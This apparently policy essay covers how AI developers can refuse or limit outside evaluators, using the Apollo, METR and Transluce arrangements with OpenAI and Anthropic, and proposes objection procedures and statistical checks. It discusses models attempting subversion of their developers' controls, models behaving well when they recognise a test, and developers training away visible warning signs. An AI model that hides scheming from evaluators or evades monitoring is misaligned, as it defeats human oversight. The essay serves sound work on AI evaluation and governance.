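
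The researchers feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals to end its work with METR or give auditors much less access. The work with METR has not ended, since OpenAI announced a new agreement with it in November. Reduced access is harder to rule out, because Transluce does not consider its access comparable to an employee's.

Suppose, hypothetically, that Korbak joined an evaluating organisation and it proposed him for a team at OpenAI. He would be unusually well qualified, because he has worked for both Anthropic and OpenAI and knows how OpenAI monitors its models. OpenAI could object that he had left recently and that it had fired him over confidential information. Both objections would sound reasonable, but together they would exclude someone who knows OpenAI's weaknesses very well.

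Even a fair rule on breaches probably excludes more strict evaluators than lenient ones, because people worried about a problem are more likely to tell outsiders. In an earlier dispute of this kind, OpenAI fired Leopold Aschenbrenner in 2024 for alleged leaking. He said the firing followed a memo about poor security that he had shared with the board. *OpenAI #8*, a post on the blog thezvi, summarises his account with the warning that it is only one side of the story.

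A narrower rule would reduce this problem without ignoring real leaks. It could require an admitted breach or a finding by someone outside the company, under a written rule that was in force at the time. Lawful reports to a regulator or the company's board should not count. But a company might then have to let in a probable leaker while the case was undecided, so it should be able to ask for extra precautions in the meantime.

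### Missing expertise

An evaluator who doesn't understand AI models can raise false alarms or waste the time of the developer's staff. The Frontier Model Forum says that people who repeat a developer's tests need both technical skill and knowledge of the risk, such as a biologist's knowledge for tests on biological weapons. That is a reasonable standard for a team, but one member rarely needs to meet all of it, so adding a specialist is usually better than refusing someone who lacks one skill.

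Developers are also unlikely to complain about an evaluator whose ignorance helps them. Eric Syphard of the contractor Booz Allen told Curi that many evaluations do not measure how often a model writes software with vulnerabilities, or how much its answers vary. An evaluator who left these out might well produce a more flattering report. The organisation that sends the evaluators should therefore decide who is competent, using criteria it published before anyone knew who was on the team.

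Lack of expertise is a stronger reason to refuse someone if they would handle something dangerous. A company could refuse to let someone with no laboratory training run a biological experiment, though that person could still read the results.

### Hostility and ideology

The dispute over evaluators' beliefs became prominent in September 2026, when AI companies were starting to choose embedded evaluators. Curi reported attacks on some evaluators, including people at METR, for their ties to *effective altruism*, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good. Many of its members consider advanced AI a grave danger to humanity.

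Critics, including some White House officials and AI executives, also considered the existing evaluators too closely tied to the top companies. One of the lead outside investigators of the Hugging Face incident is married to Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit foundation. Another person had recently left Anthropic for METR.

METR replied that it takes no funding from frontier labs and that Christiano joined the board after the investigation ended. AI companies and safety officials added that the field has always been small and that former lab employees are well suited to evaluating models.

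These replies address money and timing but not belief. Bak-Coleman would also consider the answer on money incomplete, since he complains that AEF-1 does not require evaluators to disclose their donors' stakes in AI companies.

The two complaints seem to predict opposite mistakes, since fear of AI would make an evaluator's reports too alarming and friendships at the labs would make them too kind. Critics could reconcile the complaints by arguing that these evaluators are harsh on AI in general but gentle with companies whose leaders share their fears. That would be a serious bias, particularly in a comparison between companies, but the reported personal ties are not enough to establish it.

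The critics' concern about a field in which most people think alike is also fair. If every evaluator expects models to scheme against their developers, they may look too hard for scheming and not hard enough for ordinary security faults. This is a reason to add people with other views rather than to exclude those already there.

Ideology fails the third test badly as a ground for refusing an individual. A developer might refuse an evaluator who thinks advanced AI will probably kill everyone, but it has little reason to refuse one who thinks the danger is imaginary. Both have strong prior beliefs, and the second is more likely to miss a dangerous flaw. People who worry about a risk are also the most likely to have spent years learning how to detect it.

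Hostility to a particular company is a better reason for refusing an evaluator if the evidence concerns the evaluator's conduct. Someone who has repeatedly published false claims about OpenAI and refused to correct them is a poor choice to evaluate it, but someone whose published claims are harsh and accurate may be a very good choice. Someone who has already announced a conclusion on the exact question under review is a harder case. A colleague could take that question while the person worked on the rest.

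### What to try before refusing someone

Many of these risks call for a restriction on the person rather than a refusal.

**Recusal from one topic** is often the least disruptive option. If six evaluators share eight topics equally, refusing one person removes a sixth of the work (about 17 percent), while recusing that person from one topic removes a forty-eighth (about 2 percent). The loss is larger if the person knows that topic best, as someone who built the developer's monitoring system would. Bak-Coleman describes a useful compromise at two American heart associations, where guideline panel members with ties to a competing drug or device maker can join the discussion but cannot vote on the recommendations affected. A former employee could likewise tell colleagues where to look and let them make the finding.

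**Monitored workstations** protect files. The company can supply the computer, block copying and record what each evaluator opens. An evaluator could still remember a training method, and the records would show the company which evaluators were searching most thoroughly for problems. An outside custodian could hold the records and release them only if there were evidence of a leak.

**Cooling-off periods** work better against leaks that happen through memory, because secrets lose value as the technology changes. Developers have good reasons to ask for them when people move from a developer to an evaluator or between two developers. A cooling-off period for people moving from an evaluator to a developer reduces the temptation to write a favourable report in the hope of a job, so the evaluating organisation will probably have to insist on it.

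**A second opinion** is a suitable response to worries about an evaluator's expertise or beliefs. Another evaluator with a different outlook can check a disputed finding using the same evidence, and the report can include both views if the two evaluators still disagree.

It is sensible to refuse an inspector or auditor who currently works for a rival or a foreign intelligence service. Rules about files and topics would not make it safe to admit them, because they could follow every rule and still tell that employer the same evening what they had learned.

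## Admitting an evaluator but limiting what they see

A developer that cannot refuse a strict evaluator, or wants to avoid the publicity of refusing one, can admit the evaluator and limit what they see. Need-to-know limits are ordinary security practice, and a company may impose them without wanting to weaken the evaluation. They can still have the same effect as a refusal, because even a strict evaluator needs detailed material to find problems. If a strict evaluator and a lenient one receive the same polished summary, they will probably write similar reports.

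### How a limit can replace a refusal

The simplest limit is to withhold material from the whole team. Apollo Research argues that outsiders who tested only finished models could not have caught the problem behind the Hugging Face attack, because it arose much earlier in development.

A company can also show material to only some of the team. If an evaluating organisation sends six people and the company picks two of them to read the training data, it has effectively refused the other four for that part of the work, though all six names may still appear on the report.

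Delay also limits what an evaluator sees. In a six-week pilot, a request that takes two weeks to answer uses up a third of the time, even if it is granted.

Evaluators often learn from employees what to ask for, so limits on conversation can keep them from requesting an awkward test result they have never heard of. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that employees help outsiders find their blind spots. Von Arx said that only two of OpenAI's four assessors seemed to have permission to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages.

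An invented example shows how much limiting what evaluators see can reduce their chance of finding a flaw. Suppose a developer has four models, each trained in five stages, so there are 20 parts to examine. There is a 20 percent chance that one of the parts contains a serious flaw. A strict evaluator who examines the right part finds the flaw 80 percent of the time, and a lenient one finds it 40 percent of the time. Neither raises false alarms.

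| Evaluator and access | Chance of finding the flaw, if there is one | Chance of a flaw after a clean report |
|---|---|---|
| Strict, all 20 parts | 80% | 5% |
| Lenient, all 20 parts | 40% | 13% |
| Strict, 10 parts | 40% | 13% |
| Strict, one part | 4% | 19% |

Showing the strict evaluator only half the parts weakens a clean report as much as using the lenient evaluator instead. If the evaluator sees a single part, a clean report reduces the chance of a flaw only from 20 to 19 percent. These figures are for a flaw that is equally likely to be in any part. A developer that knew where the flaw was could show the evaluator a different part, and the clean report would then be no evidence against a flaw.

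### Who decides what the evaluator needs

The developer usually decides what an evaluator sees. Transluce can request more access during its pilot, but OpenAI chooses whether to grant it. A developer knows better than anyone what a document would reveal to a rival, but it also has the most to lose from what the evaluator might find. Even an honest engineer may leave out the record of a problem they believe they have fixed.

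An evaluator is better placed to judge what the question requires, but doesn't bear the cost of a leak and so has little reason to ask for less. How serious this is depends on the secret. Apollo Research's *We need 3rd party Training-Run Assessments* (2026) distinguishes two kinds:

- *Diffuse* secrets, such as training data, are valuable mainly in bulk. The developer can let evaluators read them on its own machines and restrict how much data leaves.
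- *Concentrated* secrets, such as details of a training algorithm, fit into a few sentences. Once an evaluator has learned one, the developer has little protection beyond a confidentiality agreement.

The case for leaving the decision to the developer is therefore much stronger for an algorithm than for a large set of training records.

A neutral third party could decide disputed requests, as a judge does when companies litigate over source code. This person would have to understand AI training and rule within days. They might also need to see the secret to rule on it, which would add another person who could leak it.

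Technical methods can sometimes let an evaluator check confidential material without seeing it. In one arrangement that Apollo proposes, the evaluator writes instructions for an AI model that searches training data for signs of scheming. The developer runs the search and returns only the scores. Apollo concedes that adapting the instructions to a particular training run will almost certainly require access to some raw data. The developer would also see the evaluator's methods, and could train a model to pass the evaluation. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) therefore explores cryptographic and hardware-based ways to protect both sides' secrets.

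### What Apollo and OpenAI announced

Apollo Research's agreement with OpenAI was the first public test of who controls an embedded evaluator's scope. Before the agreement, Apollo had warned in *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) that embedded evaluations "may not amount to much" if evaluators lacked access, resources or influence over decisions. On 1 October, Apollo's *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026) listed four claims that a developer must be able to make with confidence. They concern *subversion*, a model's attempts to undermine the methods its developers use to align or control it or its successors.

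OpenAI announced on 16 November that Apollo would assess four very similar claims in two stages. Mowshowitz quotes OpenAI's wording, which differs a little from Apollo's:

| Subject | Apollo, October | OpenAI, November |
|---|---|---|
| Training | It did not incentivise subversion | The same |
| Tests | They suggest the model has no propensity for subversion | They do not elicit subversion |
| Internal use | Models never attempted subversion | Models have not attempted it |
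| Reasoning behind subversion | It would be detected | It would be detectable |

Two of OpenAI's versions are easier to satisfy, because a model that recognises a test can behave well during it and still have a propensity for subversion, and reasoning can be detectable even if nobody looks for it. Apollo Research used the weaker wording in its announcement of the pilot, so it may not have minded the change.

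For the first stage, OpenAI promised Apollo selected public and unreleased models, including copies saved at different points in training. Apollo would also get relevant training data, records of how OpenAI had intervened in training, and behaviour that OpenAI's monitoring systems had flagged. Researchers would be available to explain the material. Apollo's six evaluators would produce two public reports over the four months, one on training incentives and the other on the remaining subjects.

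This is a broad list, but "selected" left OpenAI a lot of room. Apollo's announcement also mentioned "scoped rules of access".

### The dispute of December 2026

By 4 December, Apollo was complaining publicly that OpenAI had narrowed the assessment. Its head of research, Alex Meinke, wrote on social media that OpenAI had interpreted the full scope as "one part of one model's training" (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit*).

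If Meinke is right, Apollo could examine only the first claim, and only for a small part of the training. Training data from one model can't show whether other models attempted subversion while OpenAI's staff were using them.

Mark Chen, OpenAI's head of research, called the statement a "mischaracterization of the initial access we were intending on giving Apollo" and was disappointed by what he saw as an attempt to influence a decision during negotiations. OpenAI's chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, told Axios that the company had acted on safety and not only talked about it. Neither executive's reported remarks specify what the initial access would have been.

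Nightingale sided with Apollo in a memo that Faisal quotes. Nightingale argued that the access was less than OpenAI had announced in November, which was already less than the "employee-like" access Altman had promised. It considered the access insufficient to assess the four claims. Its researchers thought that Apollo might not be able to reach a definitive finding, according to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026). EconoTimes also reports that Apollo had already described the terms as too weak for embedded work to be credible. Apollo had apparently accepted less than it wanted and was now objecting to a further reduction.

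Meinke and Chen may have been describing different things, since Meinke wrote about the "full scope" and Chen about "initial access". OpenAI may have planned to start with a small part of the assessment and add more, which would fit the heading "Scoping and iteration" in its protocols for these assessments. Or it may have cut the assessment and described the cut as a first step only after Apollo complained. The public statements are consistent with both explanations. The written scope, or OpenAI's messages to Apollo about it, would probably show which is right, but neither side has published them.

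OpenAI could fairly reply that starting small was partly Apollo Research's idea. In July, Apollo suggested pilots in which a developer shares only the data from between two nearby points in training, or gives access to an outdated run. But those pilots were meant to develop methods and build trust, and would not have supported conclusions about four broad claims. METR's first alignment assessment at OpenAI also covers a single training run. OpenAI announced that limit at the start, so nobody should mistake the result for an assessment of all its models.

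Apollo also warned in July that an outsider could analyse all of a model's training data and still get a false sense of security. A developer that notices alarming reasoning might respond by training the model on nicer-looking examples. If it does this often enough, the reasoning may look clean because the warning signs have been trained away. An evaluator needs a record of what the developer saw and how it reacted to notice this. OpenAI's November list included such records, but it is unclear whether the narrower access would include them.

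Apollo could complain openly because OpenAI had agreed to let it publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work, which Apollo calls "meta-transparency". Chen's reply suggests that OpenAI did not welcome Apollo using this permission during a negotiation. But if Apollo had saved its complaint for its final report, it would have been too late to widen the assessment. As of 5 December the two sides were still talking.

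### What METR told readers about evidence they could not see

METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports show how an evaluator can be open about evidence it may not publish. One review examined Anthropic's argument, in its February 2026 report, that Claude Opus 4.6 and weaker models carried a very low risk of catastrophe through automated research. Anthropic gave METR additional non-public materials. METR also used some information from an earlier review, and described the process in an appendix.

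METR agreed with Anthropic's conclusion but was not persuaded by its argument. Anthropic had relied on a survey about how people used the model. METR found the sample too small and the questions too coarse, and noticed that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a negative one. METR would probably have rejected the conclusion on the report's evidence alone, but accepted it because of other evidence, including its own tests and the absence of public reports that the model had automated any key field.

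METR published two versions of this review. One covers the report as METR received it, and the other covers changes METR expected Anthropic to make. METR recommended the first to readers. Without the first version, a company could use an evaluator's criticism to revise its report and then publish only the evaluator's approval of the revision.

The missing evidence mattered more in October 2026, when METR reviewed Anthropic's claim that the risk from misaligned models was low as of July. METR's best guess was that the claim was correct, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. But Anthropic had left some examples out of the public version of its report, and these led METR to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

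Readers can tell the direction of the error from METR's disclosure, but they can't check its size. Readers of METR's heavily redacted November assessment of Anthropic also had to rely on METR's judgement. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that nobody can develop safety standards from opaque judgement. This is a good objection to treating METR's summary as proof, but the summary is still worth including, because without it readers would not even know which way to adjust their views.

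### Managed access in arms control

Nuclear inspectors work under a better rule for protecting secrets. Under Article 7 of the Additional Protocol, a state can ask for *managed access* to a location to protect commercial secrets, physical security or information that would help someone build a weapon. For example, the state might cover a machine whose design is secret.

The state's arrangements must not stop the IAEA from doing what is necessary to give credible assurance that the location has no undeclared nuclear material or activities. That includes resolving questions about whether the state's declarations are correct and complete. The state can hide a machine, but it must give the inspectors another way to answer their questions, such as taking samples from nearby surfaces.

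Brazil, which had no additional protocol, reached a similar compromise in 2004. It had hidden the centrifuges at its Resende enrichment plant behind screens, citing commercial secrets. After months of argument, the IAEA reportedly agreed to view the pipes and connections around them instead.

Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a member state can request a challenge inspection when it suspects another of violating it. The inspected state may cover equipment, log off computers and, in exceptional cases, let only individual inspectors into certain areas. It must make every reasonable effort to show that whatever it shielded has nothing to do with the suspected violation. The inspectors report on how much access and cooperation they received. Member states have apparently never used this procedure.

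An AI contract could apply the same principle. If OpenAI wanted to keep a training method secret from Apollo, it would have to give Apollo another way to find out whether training had encouraged subversion. OpenAI might run Apollo's checks itself and let Apollo inspect raw records that Apollo picked at random.

The comparison is imperfect because an inspector can often detect uranium without learning how a centrifuge works, while an evaluator may need to know the secret to answer a question about AI training. Apollo notes that to analyze training records usefully, an evaluator needs details such as the training objective and how the developer filters out bad attempts. Sometimes nothing can substitute for the secret information, and the evaluator should then report that it could not reach a conclusion.

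Enforcement is also weaker for AI evaluators than for the IAEA, which can take an unanswered question to its Board. Except where a law such as the EU's AI Act compels access, an AI evaluator can usually do little more than complain to the company's own oversight bodies, publish or leave.

### Spotting a narrow evaluation

When a company refuses a person, the evaluating organisation knows which of its proposed evaluators is missing. A narrowed scope is harder to spot, because the work still ends in a report with authors, methods and findings. Six people working for four months put in 24 person-months whether they examine 20 parts or one. In the invented example, a reader who wrongly thought a clean report covered all 20 parts would put the chance of a flaw at 5 percent when it was 19 percent.

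Readers can judge each conclusion in such a report by asking whether the evaluator could have reached the opposite one with the material available. Suppose Apollo saw only part of one model's training and reported no sign of subversion during internal use. That statement would be true, but Apollo could not have found such a sign even if OpenAI's records contained many.

An evaluator can fail this test on one claim and pass it on another, so the report should state the result for each claim rather than give a single verdict on "alignment".

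### Publishing what the developer declined

Evaluators have not always been free to describe the limits on their work. Some contracts with outside testers made their own terms confidential, according to excerpts in OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025). Testers also needed OpenAI's written approval before publishing research based on the work.

Transluce has negotiated something better. It will report publicly what access it requested, what OpenAI approved or declined, and how this affected its conclusions. It can also disclose whether redactions meaningfully affected them. A record of this kind might look like the following, with invented entries:

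| Request | Asked | Answered | Result | Effect on the conclusions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Records of failed tests | Day 3 | Day 5 | Approved | None |
| Interview with the monitoring team | Day 4 | Day 25 | Approved | Too late to follow up two leads |
| Results for an older model | Day 10 | Day 12 | Declined | No conclusion about whether behaviour changed |

The dates matter because a late approval can do as much harm as a refusal. Counting approvals alone would also be misleading, because this company approved two of the three requests, but the evaluator still could not answer one of its questions and had to leave another part unfinished.

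Publication is only a partial remedy, since the company can still refuse. It also covers only the requests that evaluators make. An evaluator that expects a refusal may not ask, particularly if it hopes to return for a larger project, and the record would then show no conflict. A request about a secret project may also be hard to describe without revealing that the project exists.

The agreement also bars Transluce from publishing results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, though Transluce will have access to at least one. Its public findings will therefore cover only released models, even if the most worrying behaviour appears in an internal one. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee will receive the complete, unredacted findings, and the public would depend on it to act on any such behaviour.

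Evaluators can learn more about what material exists by first asking for an index of the tests, models and records that bear on each claim. A developer could refuse or leave items out, but a refusal would go into the published record, and an employee who knew of an omission would have a specific document to correct.

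## Writing an objection procedure and checking how it is used

A good objection clause lets a developer refuse an evaluator for working for a rival, but not for finding many problems. Wording can only partly achieve this, because a developer may have both an honest reason and a bad one for refusing the same person. So the evaluating organisation also needs to keep records that could reveal a pattern in the refusals.

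### Who nominates the evaluators

A developer that nominates its own evaluators can match their skills to its systems, but it can also leave out strict people without having to object to them. The evaluating organisation could nominate them instead, since it knows its staff better and is responsible for their report. An outside body could also make the nominations.

*Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (2026) grades auditors by who controls them. A company that reviews itself gets the lowest grade. A separate organisation paid by the company ranks higher, and this is the usual arrangement for outside audits of algorithms. The top grade requires that someone other than the company appoint and pay the auditor, and that the auditor have enforceable rights of access. Having an outsider nominate the auditor is therefore only part of the remedy if the developer still controls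 the auditor's pay or access.

The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (Nicholas Garcia and Caroline Siegel Singh, September 2026) proposes a federal clearinghouse that would accredit auditing firms, help to fund them through an opt-in industry fee, and assign them to audits, so that developers could no longer pick a lenient firm. But the clearinghouse would apparently assign firms rather than individuals, so developers might still ask for a right to refuse particular staff. Garcia and Siegel Singh also warn that federal agencies face growing partisan influence, and a federal clearinghouse might face it too.

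An association of evaluators could nominate people instead, but it might not be neutral either. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) found the same names recurring on the boards of the AI Evaluator Forum's twelve members. For example, one METR board member had been a founding adviser at Transluce. These ties don't prove favouritism, but such an association might be slow to nominate its members' critics.

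For a private contract, the evaluating organisation is usually the best choice to nominate people. It should propose a ranked list of more people than it needs, so that a replacement is ready. If a developer receives eight unranked names for six places, it can choose the six it prefers, effectively refusing two people without giving reasons.

### Silence and time limits

Requiring the developer's approval protects the developer if an email is lost or a background check runs late. If silence counts as acceptance, the developer can't block someone by never replying, which is why newer arms control rules work this way. The contract can deal with lost emails by requiring the developer to acknowledge the list within a day, and the organisation to telephone if the developer doesn't.

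Slow background checks are a harder problem. The developer could check the organisation's staff once a year, and the organisation could then nominate only people on the resulting list. The developer would have to object before it knew who would work on which evaluation, which would make it harder to tailor its refusals. But people's circumstances change during a year, so nominees should declare any new job, offer or investment before each evaluation.

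The time limit should suit the length of the evaluation, since a treaty's 30 days would take up most of a six-week pilot. The organisation can avoid losing any working time by sending its list early enough:

notice needed = time to object + time to reply + time to decide + time to prepare a replacement

If these steps take five, two, three and four days, the organisation has to nominate people two weeks before the start. After the deadline, the developer should be able to object only because of facts it could not reasonably have known earlier.

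### Reasons, grounds and proof

A developer that doesn't have to give reasons for refusing an evaluator can protect a confidential source and spare the evaluator a damaging accusation, but it can also refuse anyone it fears. If it must give reasons, someone can test them. The contract can let the developer give sensitive details only to the person who decides on the objection, but the evaluator should at least get a summary, because they can't respond to the objection without one.

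In American jury selection, a lawyer can challenge any number of potential jurors for cause and can remove a limited number without giving a reason. A contract could copy this by allowing the developer one refusal without reasons and requiring it to prove its grounds for any others.

The list of grounds can be short. Bak-Coleman points out that the conflict-of-interest policy of the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors is only about a page long, far shorter than AEF-1. Most of the work is in defining a few terms:

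- "Employment" should cover past work within a fixed period, consulting and job offers.
- "Working for a competitor" should include working for an organisation that a competitor controls. As Bak-Coleman notes, AEF-1's rule against control by the developer under evaluation would not by itself stop OpenAI from controlling an organisation that evaluates Anthropic, although the organisation would have to disclose any stake that OpenAI held.
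- "Owning shares" needs a rule on index funds. Brundage and colleagues note that many frontier AI companies are in stock indices, so a person may own a small part of one without ever choosing to.

The contract should also state which grounds for objection are not valid. According to Apollo's summary of its terms, which Mowshowitz quotes, OpenAI can ask Apollo to redact confidential information but "not simply because a finding is unfavorable". The same rule would work for objections to individual evaluators. A developer could object to an evaluator who had leaked a secret, but not to one whose last report was embarrassing.

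Disputes about competence would be easier to settle if the standard were set before anyone saw the inspectors' names. The EU's AI Office is developing a system for scoring outside evaluators on their qualifications and independence, and discussed a proposal with experts from 19 organisations in July, according to the European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*. A contract could eventually refer to those scores. They would not settle every objection, because the AI Office describes independence as freedom from the influence of the developer being evaluated, and a developer will worry more about the influence of its rivals.

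When an objection rests on a valid ground, the person deciding it should be able to limit the inspector's or auditor's role instead of excluding them. Brundage and colleagues suggest that recent employees of AI companies could work as subcontractors on a very specific technical task if a long cooling-off period would exclude too many experts. They would also bar lead auditors from directly owning shares in the company they audit, but other team members would only have to disclose such shares.

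The burden of proof should be on the developer, because it makes the accusation and usually has the evidence. How much proof it needs is less obvious. If a leak would do ten times as much harm as losing the evaluator, refusing the evaluator makes sense once the chance of a leak exceeds one in ten. That favours a low standard, but a developer can then justify refusing someone on almost any suspicion by describing the possible leak as catastrophic. One compromise is to require the developer to show that its objection is more likely than not to be true before it can exclude someone, and to let a reasonable suspicion justify only a temporary restriction on access to the most sensitive material.

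### Who decides, and what happens meanwhile

An arbitrator is the most practical choice for deciding objections under most contracts. Brundage and colleagues recommend arbitration as one way to settle audit disputes, provided that it does not significantly delay or obstruct the audit. The developer could instead decide its own objections, perhaps through a board committee, which would keep its secrets inside the company. The evaluating organisation could decide them quickly, but it would be judging its own staff. A regulator would have more authority than either but may have no legal role in a voluntary evaluation.

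The two sides should choose the arbitrator and a deputy when they sign the contract, because finding someone acceptable in the middle of a dispute could take weeks. A single fixed term would stop the arbitrator from hoping the developer will reappoint them. The developer could pay the arbitrator's whole fee when it loses and half when it wins, which would discourage weak objections without making a small nonprofit afraid to defend its staff.

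The contract also has to specify what happens if the arbitrator misses the deadline. If the objection then succeeds automatically, the developer gains from every delay, so the evaluator should normally be admitted with temporary restrictions.

There is a good argument for keeping an evaluator out until the arbitrator decides, since a company can't take back a secret. But then even a baseless objection removes someone for several days. The contract can treat newcomers and people already at work differently. A newcomer could start with public models and test design while waiting for the decision. Someone already at work should carry on, except with the material that the objection concerns.

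### Replacements, caps and minimum teams

The organisation should pick the replacement. If the developer picks, it can use one valid objection to swap a strict evaluator for a lenient one. The next person on the ranked list is normally the obvious choice, but the organisation should be free to skip someone who lacks the skill the team is missing.

A cap on refusals gives the developer a reason to save them for people it is seriously worried about. The cap should not cover objections that the developer proves, because a company that has used up its refusals should not have to admit a rival's consultant. Refusals without reasons need a yearly cap as well as a cap per evaluation. Otherwise, a developer allowed one such refusal in each of four evaluations could keep out four different strict evaluators in a year, or the same one four times.

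A minimum team size also protects the evaluation, but only if the developer is worse off when the team falls below it. Stopping the evaluation would benefit a developer that never wanted it, so the contract could instead extend the evaluation by the time lost and prohibit the developer from advertising it as complete. The contract should also set a minimum for each important skill, because a full team of six can't examine reinforcement learning properly if nobody on it understands the subject.

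### Objections after a harsh finding

A developer is most likely to misuse its right to object after it learns what an evaluator has found. An objection clause can therefore state that any objection made between the first unfavourable finding and the final report is presumed to be retaliation unless the developer shows that it would have objected anyway. This would provide some of the protection from retaliation that the AI Evaluator Forum's open letter calls for.

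An evaluator could abuse this rule by rushing out a criticism when they expect a complaint about their conduct. The contract therefore needs an exception for serious misconduct, such as copying confidential files. In such cases the developer could suspend the evaluator's access at once, but the arbitrator would have to review the suspension within, say, two days.

Protecting the evaluator's findings is just as important. If an evaluator has to leave, the organisation should keep their notes and have a colleague finish the work. A developer gains much less from removing an evaluator if the criticism still appears in the report.

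The developer can still choose not to invite the organisation back. To make auditors less dependent on the companies they audit, Brundage and colleagues call for urgent research on other ways to pay them, such as through insurers, funds run by regulators, or industry levies, and want progress by the end of 2026. An organisation with other income could defend one of its evaluators at less financial risk.

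### Publishing refusals

Publishing the name of everyone a developer refuses would give outsiders the most to check, but it could damage the careers of those named. Publishing only a count would protect them, but outsiders could not tell whether the developer had refused a rival's consultant or a critic it feared. A reasonable compromise is to publish the number of nominations and objections and, for each objection, the category of its grounds, the decision and the effect on the work. The evaluator should be able to allow the organisation to publish more.

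Apollo's agreement with OpenAI contains a useful model for reporting the effect of a refusal. Apollo may not publish information from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can report this and explain how it limits the conclusions. An evaluating organisation could similarly report that the developer refused its only monitoring specialist and that it therefore reached no conclusion about monitoring.

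The contract has to define a refusal broadly. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* observes that a 2021 New York City law on audits of AI hiring tools was apparently too narrow to change employers' behaviour much. If the contract requires publication only of formal written objections, it could also prove too narrow, because a developer could telephone the organisation and ask it to withdraw a name. The contract should count such requests as refusals, along with any failure to issue a pass or an account in time.

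### Stopping developers from shopping for a weaker clause

A developer that dislikes one organisation's objection clause may find another organisation that will accept a veto without reasons. Brundage and colleagues propose standard contract terms partly to prevent this kind of switching. They write that developers and evaluators currently negotiate most contracts separately and keep them confidential, and that some evaluators are never publicly identified. Standard terms would set minimum levels of access, independence and reporting, and could include an objection procedure.

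Their other proposals would make such a clause easier to apply:

- Public registers of auditors' affiliations and financial stakes would let the organisation find many conflicts before it nominates anyone.
- Auditing firms would avoid depending heavily on one client. Other fields often draw the line at 10 or 15 percent of a firm's fees, but Brundage and colleagues doubt that this would suit AI, which has few frontier developers.
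- An oversight body could run a public website showing each company's lead auditor and recent audit conclusions. It could add the number of refusals at little cost.
- An oversight body could also withdraw an auditor's credentials for serious misconduct. That penalty could apply to a firm that secretly let a client choose its staff.

If the first version of the standard terms allows a veto without reasons, every developer may come to expect one. The evaluators should therefore decide whether to allow such vetoes before they all adopt the same contract.

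### One case from nomination to decision

Suppose an organisation is about to send six people to an AI developer for 16 weeks. It nominates eight people, A to H, in order of preference. To refuse a nominee, the developer has to prove a listed ground, and an arbitrator decides.

| Day | Event |
|---|---|
| 0 | The organisation sends eight names, with their work histories and conflict declarations |
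| 4 | The developer objects to B and E |
| 5 | The time limit expires, and the other six people count as accepted |
| 7 | The organisation answers both objections |
| 10 | The arbitrator upholds the objection to B and rejects the one to E |
| 11 | G, the first reserve, takes B's place |
| 14 | A, C, D, E, F and G start work |

B advises a rival of the developer two days a month. The organisation offers to have B stop, but the contract requires a six-month wait afterwards, so the arbitrator upholds the objection. E wrote a report last year about weaknesses in the developer's monitoring. The developer accuses E of revealing confidential details in it, but the organisation produces an email in which the developer approved the text, so the arbitrator rejects the objection.

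The dispute takes up no working time because the organisation nominated people two weeks before work began. If it had sent the names on the first day and the contract had kept E out until the decision, E would have lost ten of the 112 days, or 9 percent. Ten days would be 24 percent of a six-week pilot.

If objections require no reasons, B and E are both removed on day 4, and the organisation can confirm a team of A, C, D, F, G and H the next day. This is five days faster than waiting for an arbitrator and saves the arbitrator's fee. But the team loses E, who was going to check the monitoring. If E would find a serious weakness there 60 percent of the time and H only 30 percent, the chance of missing it rises from 40 to 70 percent. The public also learns less, because it can't tell the justified refusal from the unjustified one.

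A cap of one refusal without reasons would not have prevented E's exclusion. The developer could have used that refusal on E and proved its case against B, which would have produced the same team.

### Testing refusals for a pattern

The arbitrator can judge one objection at a time but may not notice that most of them concern strict evaluators. To check for filtering, the organisation has to keep a log of everyone it nominates, including the people the developer accepts. Four of the eight entries from the invented case might look like this:

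| Person | Rated strict in advance | Serious findings about this developer in the past two years | Developer's ground | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B | No | 0 | Works for a rival | Upheld |
| E | Yes | 2 | Breach of confidentiality | Rejected |
| G | No | 1 | No objection | Replaced B |
| H | No | 0 | No objection | Reserve |

Someone has to rate the evaluators' strictness before the developer sees any names, or people may call an evaluator strict because the developer refused them. An outsider could give all the evaluators the same training records with some planted faults, then count the faults and false alarms each reports. Past findings are easier to use but less fair, because a person who has examined worse models will have found more faults. The developer must not see the ratings, because it could use them to decide whom to refuse.

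Suppose an organisation has nominated 30 evaluators to a developer over several years. An outsider rated ten of them strict in advance. The developer refused six evaluators, including at least five of the ten rated strict. If strictness had nothing to do with the refusals, the developer would have been equally likely to refuse any six of the 30.

There are 593,775 ways to choose six people from 30. In 210 of them all six are strict. In another 252 × 20 = 5,040, five are strict and one is not. The chance of at least five strict people is therefore:

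(210 + 5,040) ÷ 593,775 = 0.9 percent

Statisticians call this calculation Fisher's exact test. It gives these chances for other results:

| Strict people among the six refused | Chance if strictness doesn't matter |
|---|---|
| At least 3 | 31% |
| At least 4 | 7.6% |
| At least 5 | 0.9% |
| All 6 | 0.04% |

On average, a developer refusing people at random would refuse two strict evaluators. Refusing five would be strong evidence of filtering, but 0.9 percent is not the chance that the developer is innocent. Strict evaluators might have more real conflicts of interest, for example if many of them used to work for rivals. The test can show that refusals fall mostly on strict evaluators, but not why. The arbitrator's decisions help with that, since deliberate filtering is more likely if the arbitrator rejected all five accusations of conflict than if all five were proven.

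The test also misses a lot of filtering. If the developer deliberately aims three of its six refusals at strict people and makes the other three at random, it will refuse at least five strict people only 16 percent of the time.

Repeating the test makes false alarms more likely. If someone ran it on 20 separate sets of nominations, the chance of at least one result this extreme would be about 16 percent even if nobody was filtering. A suspicious result should therefore lead to an investigation before anyone imposes a penalty.

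#### Small teams and pooled records

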